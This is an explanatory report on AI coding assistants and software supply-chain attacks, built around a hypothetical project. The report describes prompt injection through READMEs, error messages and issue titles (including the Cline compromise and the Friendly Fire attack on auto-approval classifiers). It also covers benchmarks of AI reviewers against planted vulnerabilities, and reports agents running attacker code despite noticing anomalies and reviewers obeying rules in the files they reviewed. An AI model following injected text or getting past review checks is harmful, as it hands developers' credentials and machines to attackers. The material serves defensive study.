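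Checking the code that the assistant writes makes more sense than checking the files it reads. Chang and colleagues ran seven analysis tools on their renamed files, and none reported the flaw the attacker wanted, since it didn't exist yet. Two ordinary scanners, Bandit and Semgrep, flagged it in every completion that counted as a success, because the researchers defined success that way. A project that ran both scanners on all new code could have caught every one of those completions. Scanners would probably miss more of the XOXO flaws, such as the link check with a missing full stop, because finding them requires knowing what the check is for.

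The agent that wrote the flaw can sometimes find it too. When Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When not asked, each of the five models warned about it in at most 11.8% of cases. If Tomas's assistant behaves the same way, he has a decent chance of learning about the missing certificate check only if he asks for a review.

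## How can repository text make a trusted person's coding agent run an attacker's commands?

Tomas can refuse a function that his assistant suggests, but he has less chance to refuse a coding agent's commands, because the agent may run dozens of them for a single request. An attacker who can influence those commands doesn't need a flaw that survives review, testing and a release, because the harm happens on Tomas's computer as soon as the agent runs the command.

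### Ines's text, Tomas's rights

A coding agent works in a loop. It sends the model the developer's request, its built-in instructions and any project rules. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a script. The agent carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends it back to the model for the next step. After twenty steps, most of that text may be files and error messages that the developer has never read.

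Prompt injection means putting text into a model's input that the model follows as an instruction, even though the person using the model neither wrote nor approved it. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. In a repository, the injected text could be in a README, a code comment or a test.

Programmers prevent SQL injection, a similar problem in databases, by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. Developers can train it to give some parts priority, or mark which parts are data. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish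 between the two."

The NCSC suggests thinking of prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker can trick into using rights the attacker lacks. Ines can't read Larder's release password, but Tomas can, and so can an agent that he starts from his own account. If the agent follows a line that Ines wrote in `settings.py` and sends her the password, she gets it without breaking into anything, because the computer lets the agent read whatever Tomas can read.

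The centre calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", because the usual fixes for confused deputies don't work on it. A project should therefore assume that somebody will eventually fool the model, and consider what the agent could do then. An agent on a developer's laptop can often use the developer's files, keys and logins. In an automated workflow, the agent has whatever secrets and permissions the project gave the workflow, even if a stranger triggered it by opening an issue.

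### What agents read, and when they ask

Agents can ask for permission when a developer opens a folder, and again before they run a particular command. The first request, usually called a trust prompt, mainly protects against settings files, which can make an agent start other programs.

Adversa AI's *TrustFall* found that all four command-line agents it examined (Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI) start the helper programs listed in a project's settings as soon as the developer accepts the trust prompt. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, the prompt is a single dialog box, and in most cases the default answer is yes. Adversa AI also found that Claude Code used to warn specifically about these programs and offer a way to opt out, but version 2.1 removed the warning.

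Ordinary documentation doesn't need this approval. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* (2026) stresses this difference because nearly every project has a README and agents routinely read it to learn how the project works.

| What the agent reads | What the agent does with it | Trust prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| README and other documentation | Learns how to install, run and test the project | No |
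| Instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md` | Treats them as standing instructions for the project | Unclear |
| Settings that list helper programs | Starts the programs | Usually, once for the folder |
| Scripts, build files and tests | Reads them and may run them | No, but the agent may ask before running one |
| Issues and pull requests | Uses them as a task or as background | No |

The AI Now Institute also made its attack work through instruction files, but doesn't say whether a trust prompt appeared. Its researchers suspect that agents are more lenient towards these files, even in a project that nobody has checked.

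A trust prompt makes more sense for a stranger's repository than for a colleague's. Tomas would say that he trusts Larder, and he'd be right about almost everything in it, but the prompt doesn't single out the one file that Ines can edit.

### How the developer's request changes the risk

*Beyond the Payload*, a benchmark from August 2026, measures how often an agent runs planted code during everyday work. Its attacker can change any file in the repository, through a malicious pull request or by taking over a contributor's account, but doesn't know what the victim will ask the agent to do.

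The researchers planted code in 20 real projects, written in Python, JavaScript, C or Java. The code tried to send a secret to an outside server. In half of the tests it was in a file that the agent was likely to meet, and in the other half that file only started a script hidden deeper in the project. The researchers then varied three parts of the user's request:

- the task, which was to install the project, run its tests, fix a reported bug or add a requested feature;
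- the wording, which was clear, chatty and vague, extremely short, or vague and full of typing errors;
- the added guidance, which was nothing, ordinary advice on working efficiently, or the same advice with security rules.

They based the wording on 635 real prompts posted on social media. Testing every combination took 1,920 runs, all on OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4.

The attack leaked the secret in about 23% of runs overall, but the rate varied widely by task. It was 45.5% when the user asked the agent to run the tests, 24.9% for installation, 14.8% for a new feature and 8.6% for a bug fix. This is partly because an agent that runs every test will run the planted one, while an agent fixing a bug may never need to run it.

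The researchers also think that the task changes how an agent interprets a file. When asked to install axios, a JavaScript library, the agent inspected the package's configuration, noticed a suspicious command and warned the user. When asked to run the tests, it treated the planted file as part of the test setup and kept fixing and rerunning things. In a closer analysis of the two tasks, the agent warned the user in 30.9% of installation runs but only 8.2% of test runs, although it read the planted file in most runs for both tasks.

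This comparison has a weakness, because the planted code was in a configuration file for the installation task and in a test file for the other three. Agents may just be better at recognising a strange installation command than strange test code. Either way, asking an agent to run the tests is riskier than it sounds, and a maintainer might well do it to check a stranger's pull request.

The wording of the request mattered less. The attack succeeded 19.4% of the time with extremely short requests and 24.2% with clear ones. The paper gives two incompatible explanations. In one passage, the agent explores the project more thoroughly and discovers the planted files. In another, it does less work and stops before it reaches them. The second explanation fits the data better, because short requests produced slightly fewer warnings rather than more. In the paper's example, the agent ran two test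 commands instead of six and never reached the planted code. These results don't justify writing vague requests as a security measure.

Security rules led to more warnings, but didn't clearly reduce the number of successful attacks. The warnings often came after the code had already run. Tomas would at least know from such a warning to change the release password, but it wouldn't stop Ines from getting it.

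Other combinations of agent and model showed the same pattern. Running the repository's tests was the most dangerous task each time. Attacks succeeded most often against Codex, with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and least often against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. All the agents could run any command without asking, so these rates don't apply to someone who approves each command. The planted code was an undisguised command of a well-known kind, so a more careful attacker might do better.

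### A security review that runs the attacker's program

Developers who leave an agent to work for an hour can't approve every command, and few want to let it run every command unchecked. As a compromise, Claude Code's auto-mode and Codex's auto-review use an AI classifier that approves commands it classifies as safe and refers riskier ones to a person.

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now Institute demonstrated an attack on both modes, which they call Friendly Fire. It worked on these set-ups, which needed no extra plugins or special configuration:

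| Agent | Versions | Mode | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198, 2.1.199 | Auto-mode | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 |
| Codex | 0.142.4 | Auto-review | GPT-5.5 |

The researchers took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added a few files. A note in the README recommended a script for checking the project's security. The script started a malicious program, which they had disguised as the compiled version of harmless code in the same project. They asked the agent to test geopy's security. The agent read the note, examined the files, decided they were safe and ran the program without asking.

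Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, but it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files didn't belong to the official version of geopy, and in others, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code. Both models ran the program anyway. The late warnings in *Beyond the Payload* likewise didn't stop the agent from acting.

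When the researchers asked directly whether geopy's source code contained any prompt injection, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 found none, because an honest maintainer could have written the same note and a README is supposed to tell people what to run. Even a model that could perfectly separate its user's instructions from everything else would still have to decide whether to take the README's advice. The agent's decisive mistake here was judging the program to be safe.

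Milanov and Khlaaf report repeating the attack successfully many times, but they don't give a success rate. The Hacker News (2026) adds that both modes are optional and that nobody has reported a real attack of this kind. AI Now Institute concludes that better models can't fix the problem. The attack worked on four models from two companies, which is good evidence that the weakness is widespread but doesn't prove that every future model will have it. Some agents catch cruder attempts. The maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, hid an instruction in the project telling AI agents to delete its tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents didn't.

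The AI Now Institute advises against letting any agent that can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems read untrusted material. This would rule out much of what people use coding agents for, including checking unfamiliar libraries. A less drastic option is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access. The researchers object that sandboxes have flaws, and cite two in Claude Code's. But Friendly Fire stops once the program has started and doesn't try to escape a sandbox, so it isn't evidence that one would fail to contain the attack.

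This attack would be difficult for Ines because she would need to add several files, including a compiled program that a reviewer could reasonably question. It suits someone who controls a whole library or has stolen the account of someone who does.

### An error message that tells the agent what to run

A month earlier, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), two researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI, had published a demonstration with even less in the repository. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, they asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The agent installed the project and tried to start it, but the program stopped with an error message that named a setup command. The agent ran that command, as many developers would. The setup script fetched text from an internet record the attacker controlled and ran it, which gave the attacker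 remote control of the developer's account.

The malicious text was never in the repository, so an attacker could keep the record harmless during review and change it later without making a commit. A script that runs whatever an outside server sends is a well-known warning sign, and a reviewer could object to it without knowing what the server will send. Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that every file would pass review is therefore doubtful.

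The demonstration also provides little evidence of how much protection Claude Code's permission prompts offer. Hall and Engelbrecht don't name the version, the model or the permission mode. They write that nobody had to approve a suspicious command, but somebody may have approved several ordinary-looking ones. A person following the project's setup notes would also have run the attacker's commands, but would at least have had a reason to open the script. The developer using the agent saw only two lines of cheerful progress messages.

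### The Cline compromise

Text outside a repository's files can also mislead an agent. The security company Tenet planted fake bug reports in Sentry, a service that collects software errors, and The Hacker News reports that they fooled agents such as Claude Code and Cursor 85% of the time. At Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of installations, the title of a GitHub issue was enough to mislead an agent.

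Cline's maintainers set up an automated workflow on 21 December 2025 to give new issues a first response. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem* that the workflow started Claude whenever anybody opened an issue and let it run commands on the build machine. The issue's title went straight into the model's prompt. Cline had restricted the workflow's GitHub permissions so that it could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change code.

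Those restrictions didn't cover the cache. GitHub lets workflows save downloaded files, such as the libraries a project depends on, so that later runs can reuse them. The issue workflow shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who could run commands through the issue workflow could fill the cache to force out the genuine files, then save altered ones in their place. The nightly workflow would then run the altered files on a machine that held the tokens for publishing Cline.

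A month earlier, in November 2025, GitHub had made this easier by starting to clear overfull caches immediately instead of once every 24 hours. An attacker could then replace the files within minutes. The tokens for publishing nightly versions could also publish ordinary releases.

#### What the researcher demonstrated

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December. His account, *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), describes the whole route from an issue title to a malicious update, but he didn't carry out all of it against Cline. He copied the repository and used issue titles in the copy to tell Claude to install a supposed helper tool, which Claude did in every attempt. For the later steps, he relied on Cline's published workflow files and on a cache-poisoning program he had written and used successfully in other projects.

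Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. After he made it public on 9 February, Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its publishing tokens, but somebody deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The management page Cline used to check this showed no active tokens. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

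#### What is known about the theft

On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only change from the previous version was an addition that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. Its editor extensions weren't affected. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, since automated systems also download packages.

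Rizwan confirms that the flaw existed and that the thief used a token it exposed, but doesn't say how the thief got the token. Khan only presumes that the thief got it through the same flaw. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method, while Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the thief exploited the same flaw.

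The best evidence for Snyk's version comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January, twelve days before Khan's disclosure. Its title contained an instruction for Claude to install a package from the issue author's copy of Cline. Five minutes later, the author closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". The original wording closely resembled Khan's tests, which had been publicly visible in his copy of the repository. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly workflow failed in a way that Khan recognised as typical of his cache-poisoning program.

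The dates fit well, and this person likely stole the token through the issue workflow. But the archive records activity on GitHub but not on Cline's build machine, so it can't confirm that the January issue led to the February package. Bargury thinks the culprit was probably a bug hunter proving a point, because the same account had tested another company's automation a day earlier and the added software was harmless.

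OpenClaw may not be harmless, because it can run commands and open files. Snyk quotes a researcher's warning that an attacker who could send it prompts would need no other malware. Attackers had already used AI agents this way in August 2025, when they put malicious code into packages of the development tool Nx. The code searched for secrets using coding agents that developers had installed themselves.

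Cline has since removed its AI issue workflows and stopped using caches wherever it handles publishing credentials. Rizwan writes that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access."

### The same crossing at TanStack, without a model

In May 2026 an attacker used a shared cache to get from an unapproved pull request to the release process of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. The attack did not require an error by a language model. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes.

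The attacker opened a pull request that contained malicious code. GitHub held back one of TanStack's workflows because a newcomer's pull request needed approval, which never came. But another workflow, which measured the size of the finished packages, used a setting that skips this approval and built the attacker's code in the context of the main project. The code put altered files into the cache under the name the release workflow would look for. Two minutes after the workflow saved the cache, the attacker removed every change from the pull request and closed it.

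Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged two legitimate, unrelated pull requests, and each merge started the release workflow, which loaded the altered files. The malicious code read a publishing token from the build machine's memory and sent its own packages to npm. TanStack's tests failed both times, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step, but the malicious code didn't need that step.

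The person who wrote the size-measuring workflow had tried to isolate untrusted code, and had given the part that ran it read-only permissions. As at Cline, those permissions didn't control who could write to the cache. When TanStack published its account on the day of the attack, it still had to confirm some details from its logs, including whether the workflow had saved the cache as TanStack suspected. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the same chain of weaknesses.

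This attack did more harm than the one on Cline. The malware collected passwords and keys from computers that installed the packages, and tried to spread through other packages that the victims maintained. An outside researcher reported it after about 20 minutes, partly because it had broken the tests, which made it easier to notice. The software company Grafana Labs, one of the victims, reported in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the intruders had got into its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems.

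Cline replaced its permanent npm token with short-lived ones that GitHub issues to a particular workflow, so a forgotten token can't remain usable for weeks. Short-lived tokens didn't protect TanStack, however, because the attacker's code was running inside the workflow that was allowed to receive them.

A model that resisted every prompt injection would have blocked the attack through Cline's issue titles but made no difference at TanStack. Separate caches for untrusted and release workflows would have kept both attacks from reaching the release workflows. At Cline, though, an attacker could still have run commands on the machine that handled issues and stolen the Claude API key.

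## Can AI reviewers catch what human reviewers miss?

Larder's maintainers don't have time to read every pull request closely, but they could use an AI reviewer, a code model or agent that checks proposed changes. It doesn't get bored, and it's cheap. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) paid an average of about nine cents per review with Claude Opus 5.5.

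The best AI reviewers now catch most of the vulnerabilities that researchers plant in code, although they do worse when an attack is mixed in with a lot of ordinary work. But Ines's rename contains no vulnerability, and researchers don't seem to have published any test of AI reviewers on a change like hers.

### What an AI reviewer sees

An AI reviewer usually starts when someone opens a pull request. It receives the diff (the lines the change adds and removes), the author's description and some instructions from the project or the tool's maker. A simple reviewer uses only that material. An agent can also open other files, search the project's history and sometimes run the code. Both kinds then write comments and often recommend approving or rejecting the change. Some agents also fix the problems they find.

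An AI reviewer's findings are limited by the material it is given. The diff would show that Ines has renamed a setting. With the whole repository, the reviewer could confirm that no other file uses that setting. Only a review of several weeks of changes together would include both the rename and the function that Tomas's assistant later wrote.

AI reviewers also receive text that people don't see. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to agents. They found only 43 attacks on other people's agents, but more than half of these targeted the agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review code or run builds.

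### Ordinary mistakes

AI reviewers miss many ordinary bugs. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a known bug into a real project. The best systems found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, even though 78% of its comments were useful, so a maintainer who judged it by its comments would greatly overestimate how many bugs it finds. Pereira and colleagues advise projects to use AI reviewers to help people, not to decide what gets merged.

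Those systems ran on older models, but newer models also approve a lot of faulty code. Shen and colleagues asked three Claude 5.5 models to review 90 changes to Django that other agents had written. All 90 passed the usual tests, but 55 failed a stricter test. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of those 55 at its low effort setting and 45% at high effort. Some of those approvals may have been reasonable, because the original bug reports for 32 of the 55 may not have required what the stricter test checked.

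### When the description is a lie

The author of a malicious pull request also writes its description. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They reintroduced old vulnerabilities by reversing real security fixes, then presented the changes as legitimate work using 15 kinds of description. The reviewers' instructions didn't mention security.

Eight reviewers judged about 1,000 of these pull requests. The two strongest, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, performed well under most descriptions. Weaker models rejected fewer than 35% when the description claimed that somebody had already approved the change. GLM-5, which ranked between these groups, sometimes accepted code with that description but rejected over 80% of the same changes under other descriptions.

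AI reviewers often noticed false claims they could check against the code, such as a reference to tests that weren't there. Weaker models tended to believe claims they couldn't check. A project could therefore tell its AI reviewer to treat a change's description as a list of claims to verify. The rejection rates are probably lower than they would be for typical attacks, because Melo and colleagues kept only changes that at least one of two small models had approved.

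### PRWeaver: attacks in several parts

The xz attacker planted the backdoor in parts. Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) tested in *PRWeaver* whether AI reviewers can recognise attacks split up this way. They used Claude Code to create 208 attacks on ten open-source web projects, including Django and the ticket shop Pretix. Each attack came with an exploit, a program that proves the vulnerability works. They divided each attack into two to eight pull requests, usually two or three. The project passed the relevant tests at every stage, and the exploit worked only once every part was in place.

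The researchers presented each attack in four ways. A review counted as a detection only if it identified what the attacker would gain and linked this to one of the malicious pull requests. A separate model judged the reviews without being told which system had written each one. The table shows the share of attacks that each system detected.

| Model and reviewer | One pull request | Several pull requests | Several, among 16 ordinary ones | Each part combined with an ordinary change |
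|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 79% | 79% | 66% | 69% |
| Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 67% | 71% | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini in GitHub Copilot | 64% | 65% | 59% | 54% |
| Haiku 4.5 in GitHub Copilot | 61% | 62% | 56% | 51% |
| Haiku 4.5 in OpenCodeReview | 56% | 60% | 55% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCodeReview | 42% | 47% | 34% | 29% |

Splitting an attack into parts left detection unchanged or slightly higher, perhaps because the reviewer had several chances to notice something. Surrounding the attack with ordinary work made it harder to detect, especially when both were in the same pull request.

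Detection fell most when the tools had to review a whole series of pull requests at once. The researchers tested this with the three tools running Haiku 4.5 and 24 ordinary changes around each attack. The tools detected 50 to 60% of the attacks when they reviewed the pull requests one by one, but only 16 to 22% when they reviewed the series together. The combined review included all the evidence, so missing information can't explain the drop.

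Access to the project's history helped a little. Without it, detection fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. To catch attacks like these, a project should probably have an AI reviewer check each change as it arrives, with access to the history, rather than rely on one large review before a release.

An AI reviewer can find the relevant lines and still misjudge them. In one attack, two changes together let a stolen login cookie keep working after the user reset their password. The reviewer described both changes correctly but took them for a deliberate trade-off between security and convenience, and reported no problem.

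Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in the study, is now well behind the best. A current model might perform much better on a long series.

### CyberDual: does the exploit still work?

In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used newer models and judged each review by its effect on the code. Six models acted as attackers. They had to hide a vulnerability in maintenance work on one of 14 C and C++ libraries, including curl and xz, and write an exploit that crashed the altered code but not a clean version. This produced 1,088 valid attacks.

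The three reviewers were Claude Code with Sonnet 5, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-6-Sol. They could run commands and edit the code, but they never saw the exploit. After each review, the researchers ran the exploit on the code the reviewer left, so a reviewer that rejected the change but repaired the wrong line got no credit.

The table shows how often the exploit still worked after review.

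| How the attack arrived | Valid attacks | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol | Attacks that beat all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One commit, written from a task description | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0 |
| One commit, written with the project's real fix at hand | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% | 11 |
| Hidden in a series of 50 to 199 real commits | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% | 17 |

Overall, Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the valid attacks, Opus 4.8 caught 88% and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. Fewer than 3% got past all three. But about one in six attempts to spread an attack over real commits ended with a working exploit, even counting attempts where the attacking model refused or failed to produce a valid attack.

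As in PRWeaver, the surrounding work made attacks harder to spot. Sonnet 5 reviewed 143 of the attacks both in the full series of commits and in a shorter version with only the altered commits and any later ones that depended on them. It caught 80% in the full series and 90% in the shorter version, although the final code was identical.

When a Claude model missed an attack, it had usually approved the change. GPT-6-Sol had more often rejected the change and then repaired the wrong code, which could lead a maintainer to think the problem was gone. In over a third of the attacks that Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Sol missed in the long series, the reviewer hadn't looked at any of the lines the attacker had planted.

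### Why the two sets of rates don't compare

The AI reviewers in CyberDual caught about nine in ten attacks, while those in PRWeaver caught between four and eight in ten when the whole attack was in one pull request. The tests were too different for this gap to show how much AI reviewers improved between the two studies.

| | PRWeaver | CyberDual |
|---|---|---|
| Type of flaw | Faults in web projects, such as in logins and payments | Memory errors in C and C++ libraries |
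| Reviewer's task | The tool's normal review | Find and repair exploitable memory errors |
| What counts as success | The review identifies the planted flaw | The exploit stops working |
| Models | Up to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-6-Sol |

A reviewer that can run code is also well placed to find memory errors, because standard tools can stop the program and report the error when it happens. A faulty permission check lets the wrong person in without triggering such a report. A reviewer in CyberDual could also succeed without understanding the attack, for example by removing the affected feature, because the researchers didn't check whether the repaired code still worked.

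Both teams finalised their attacks before the reviews began. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* that attackers who can revise their code after feedback do better than tests like these suggest.

### What helped reviewers

In CyberDual, reviewers that ran the code caught more attacks than those that only read it. On attacks written with access to the real fix, Opus 4.8 caught 94% when it built or ran code and about 70% when it didn't. Sonnet 5 wrote its own test input in 73% of the reviews that caught an attack and 40% of those that missed one. Part of this difference may arise because reviewers are more likely to test code they have already identified as suspicious.

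Running the project's existing tests was no substitute for reading the commits. Sonnet 5 once ran all 22 of xz's tests and about 800,000 automatically generated inputs without opening the altered commits. Everything passed, and it approved the attack, which the other two reviewers caught.

An AI reviewer that runs a stranger's code needs an isolated environment, which the researchers' reviewer had. In the Friendly Fire attack, the reviewing agent ran the attacker's program.

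Attacks were also more likely to get past the Claude reviewers when they left out a regression test, which checks that an old bug hasn't come back. Projects often add one when they fix a vulnerability. Attacks that left out the test that came with the real fix got past each reviewer about a third of the time. Those that included every line of the test got through 5% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 2% against Opus 4.8. Most of the attacks without the test were also incomplete fixes, so the missing test may not be why they got through. Still, a maintainer can easily require a security fix to come with a test that fails on the old code.

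GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed, so adding a second reviewer from another company would have helped. The two Claude models tended to miss the same attacks when these were based on real fixes, but in the long series they mostly missed different ones, so a second model from the same company would have helped there too.

The second reviewer won't always be the stronger one. In a smaller test on V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, GPT-6-Sol missed 12 of the 17 valid attacks in a long series and Sonnet 5 missed 8, including 6 that both missed.

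These comparisons come from reviews the researchers had already run. The researchers suggest defences such as requiring reviewers to read every changed line and test it with new input, but they didn't repeat the reviews with those rules in place.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

Rejecting a malicious change doesn't help much if the reviewer objects to something other than the vulnerability, because the author can fix that problem and resubmit the change with the vulnerability still there. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored the decision and the explanation separately.

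In one test, CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, was given 31 pull requests that were unsafe to merge. It blocked 24 of them but identified the real vulnerability in only 16. One change lacked an ownership check, which let users of one project reach another project's data. CodeRabbit blocked that change for a different reason, the way a web page displayed secrets.

CodeRabbit performed especially poorly on changes that lacked a necessary check. It blocked 9 of the 14 but identified the missing check in only 3. PRGuard, the researchers' own tool, also blocked 9 and identified the problem in all 9. It first identifies what could be wrong, then searches the rest of the repository for evidence.

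CodeRabbit also missed the vulnerability in all seven cases where the evidence was outside the files the pull request changed, though it identified 16 of the other 24. The sample is small, and the comparison may favour PRGuard because an earlier version of it first discovered 12 of the 31 vulnerabilities. But the weakness matters for Larder, because the flaw in Tomas's function is a missing check.

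### False alarms

A reviewer that rejected every change would never let an attack through, so a project also needs to know how often the reviewer rejects honest work. Neither PRWeaver nor CyberDual reports this. Other studies do, but on small samples:

| Study | Safe changes | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, PRGuard | 50 security fixes | 4 or 5, depending on the model |
| Chen and colleagues, CodeRabbit | 6 security fixes | 0 |
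| Shen and colleagues, three Claude 5.5 models | 35 correct changes, each reviewed nine times | 27 of 315 reviews |
| Gong and colleagues, six reviewer set-ups | 33 security fixes, each reviewed six times | 0 of 198 reviews |

The zero in the last row comes from only 33 different fixes, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Most of the false alarms in the study by Shen and colleagues flagged behaviour that the project's official fix also had.

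Suppose Larder receives 1,000 honest pull requests and one malicious one in a year, and its AI reviewer rejects 9% of the honest ones, roughly the rate for the Claude 5.5 models. The maintainers would have to look into about 90 false alarms. Even if the reviewer was certain to reject the attack, only about one rejection in 90 would be correct, and the maintainers might have stopped taking rejections seriously before it came. A second reviewer could nearly double the false alarms if either one could reject a change.

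Larder's real rate could be quite different, because these samples consist of bug and security fixes, while many pull requests only correct spelling or update a document.

### When there is no flaw to find

All the attacks in these benchmarks contain a real vulnerability, and PRWeaver and CyberDual also require a working exploit. Ines's rename couldn't qualify for either because it doesn't make Larder itself less secure.

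The closest test involves instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, where a change can alter what a model does without introducing any faulty code. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 2,870 pull requests that changed such files. In 71.9% of them, no human or AI made a comment assessing the change to the file. The true share is probably higher, because the sample included only pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author.

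The researchers then gave three AI reviewers 446 of the pull requests, along with the full repository. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 valid concerns about these changes. OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, raised 3.9% of them, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 raised 3.2%, and Codex with GPT-5.5 raised 1.3%. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), a similar test on ordinary code, four tools together found about 40% of the issues.

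In 98 cases, a person had questioned whether an instruction should exist, which is the kind of question someone would have to ask about Ines's rename. No AI reviewer raised that question in more than five of those cases. AI reviewers can also load the file under review as their own instructions, and in several cases they obeyed the rules they were meant to assess.

These rates come from honest changes, though, and about a third of the human concerns were that the file left something out. AI reviewers also got no credit for good points that no human had made. They might be much better at spotting a planted instruction than the rates suggest, but probably not at spotting a new name for a setting, which doesn't look like an instruction.

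An AI reviewer could run likely requests through a coding assistant with both the old name and the new one, which few people would have time to do. Nobody seems to have tested such a reviewer.

A misleading name might also affect the reviewer. In CyberDual's long series, 39% of the attacks that rewrote a comment survived Sonnet 5's review, compared with 18% of the others, although the difference weakened once the researchers accounted for the project and the attacker. If comments can reassure a reviewer, the name `SUPPLIER_TEST_URL` might make a missing certificate check look normal to Larder's AI reviewer, as it did to Tomas's assistant.

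An AI reviewer still has a better chance with Tomas's function than with the rename, because the function contains a real flaw. Larder would benefit from this only if it sent its maintainers' changes to the AI reviewer, not just those of volunteers like Ines.

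## Which repository and workflow rules stop a planted trigger?

Larder's maintainers could agree to review each other's changes, but people forget such agreements when they're in a hurry. GitHub can enforce this one by refusing to merge any change without an approval. Projects can also restrict who can start automated jobs, what an agent can read and what its commands can access. These rules make many attacks much harder, but Ines's rename gets past nearly all of them.

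### Rules about approval

If a project requires a review, GitHub won't merge a pull request until someone with write access, other than the author, approves it. This stops a maintainer from merging their own changes unseen. It is weaker against someone who has stolen a maintainer's account, because they can open the pull request from a new account and approve it from the stolen one. The rule also doesn't ensure that the reviewer reads carefully, so the maintainer who merged Ines's rename in a minute would have satisfied it.

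The rule is more useful to Larder if it also covers maintainers' own changes, including administrators'. A colleague would then have to approve Tomas's download function and could see that the certificate check is missing.

A project can also name owners for particular files and require one of them to approve any change. Obvious candidates are workflow files, build scripts, the list of owners and instruction files for agents, such as `CLAUDE.md`. Pillar Security reports that during the hackerbot-claw campaign, the attacking agent replaced one project's instruction file to try to turn the project's AI reviewer against it. The reviewer, Claude Code, refused the new instructions within 82 seconds. An owner's approval comes too late if the AI reviewer loads that file from the unmerged pull request, so an AI reviewer should load its instructions from the main branch.

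Code ownership rules apply to individual files, but a trigger in one file can affect code in another. The owner of Larder's download code would have no say over a rename in `settings.py`, and few projects would treat an unused setting as sensitive.

Another rule covers changes made after the review. A contributor could get approval for a spelling correction, then push a malicious line before anyone merges it. GitHub can cancel earlier approvals whenever new commits arrive. A stricter setting requires someone other than the last person to push to approve the latest version. Neither setting stops Ines, because the reviewer sees the whole rename and approves it.

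Requiring signed commits helps prevent people from committing under someone else's name. Git lets anyone put any name and email address on a commit, while a signature shows that the commit came from someone with a particular secret key. It doesn't show that the code is safe. Jia Tan, for example, signed the malicious xz releases. An attacker who takes over a GitHub account can also edit files through the website, where GitHub adds its own signature. And if a developer's coding agent can use the developer's key, a signature doesn't show that the developer has read the code.

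SLSA, the supply-chain framework, combines several of these ideas in its source requirements, which have four levels:

1. The project uses version control.
2. The project keeps a lasting history, with a record of how each version came about.
3. The hosting service continuously enforces the project's own rules.
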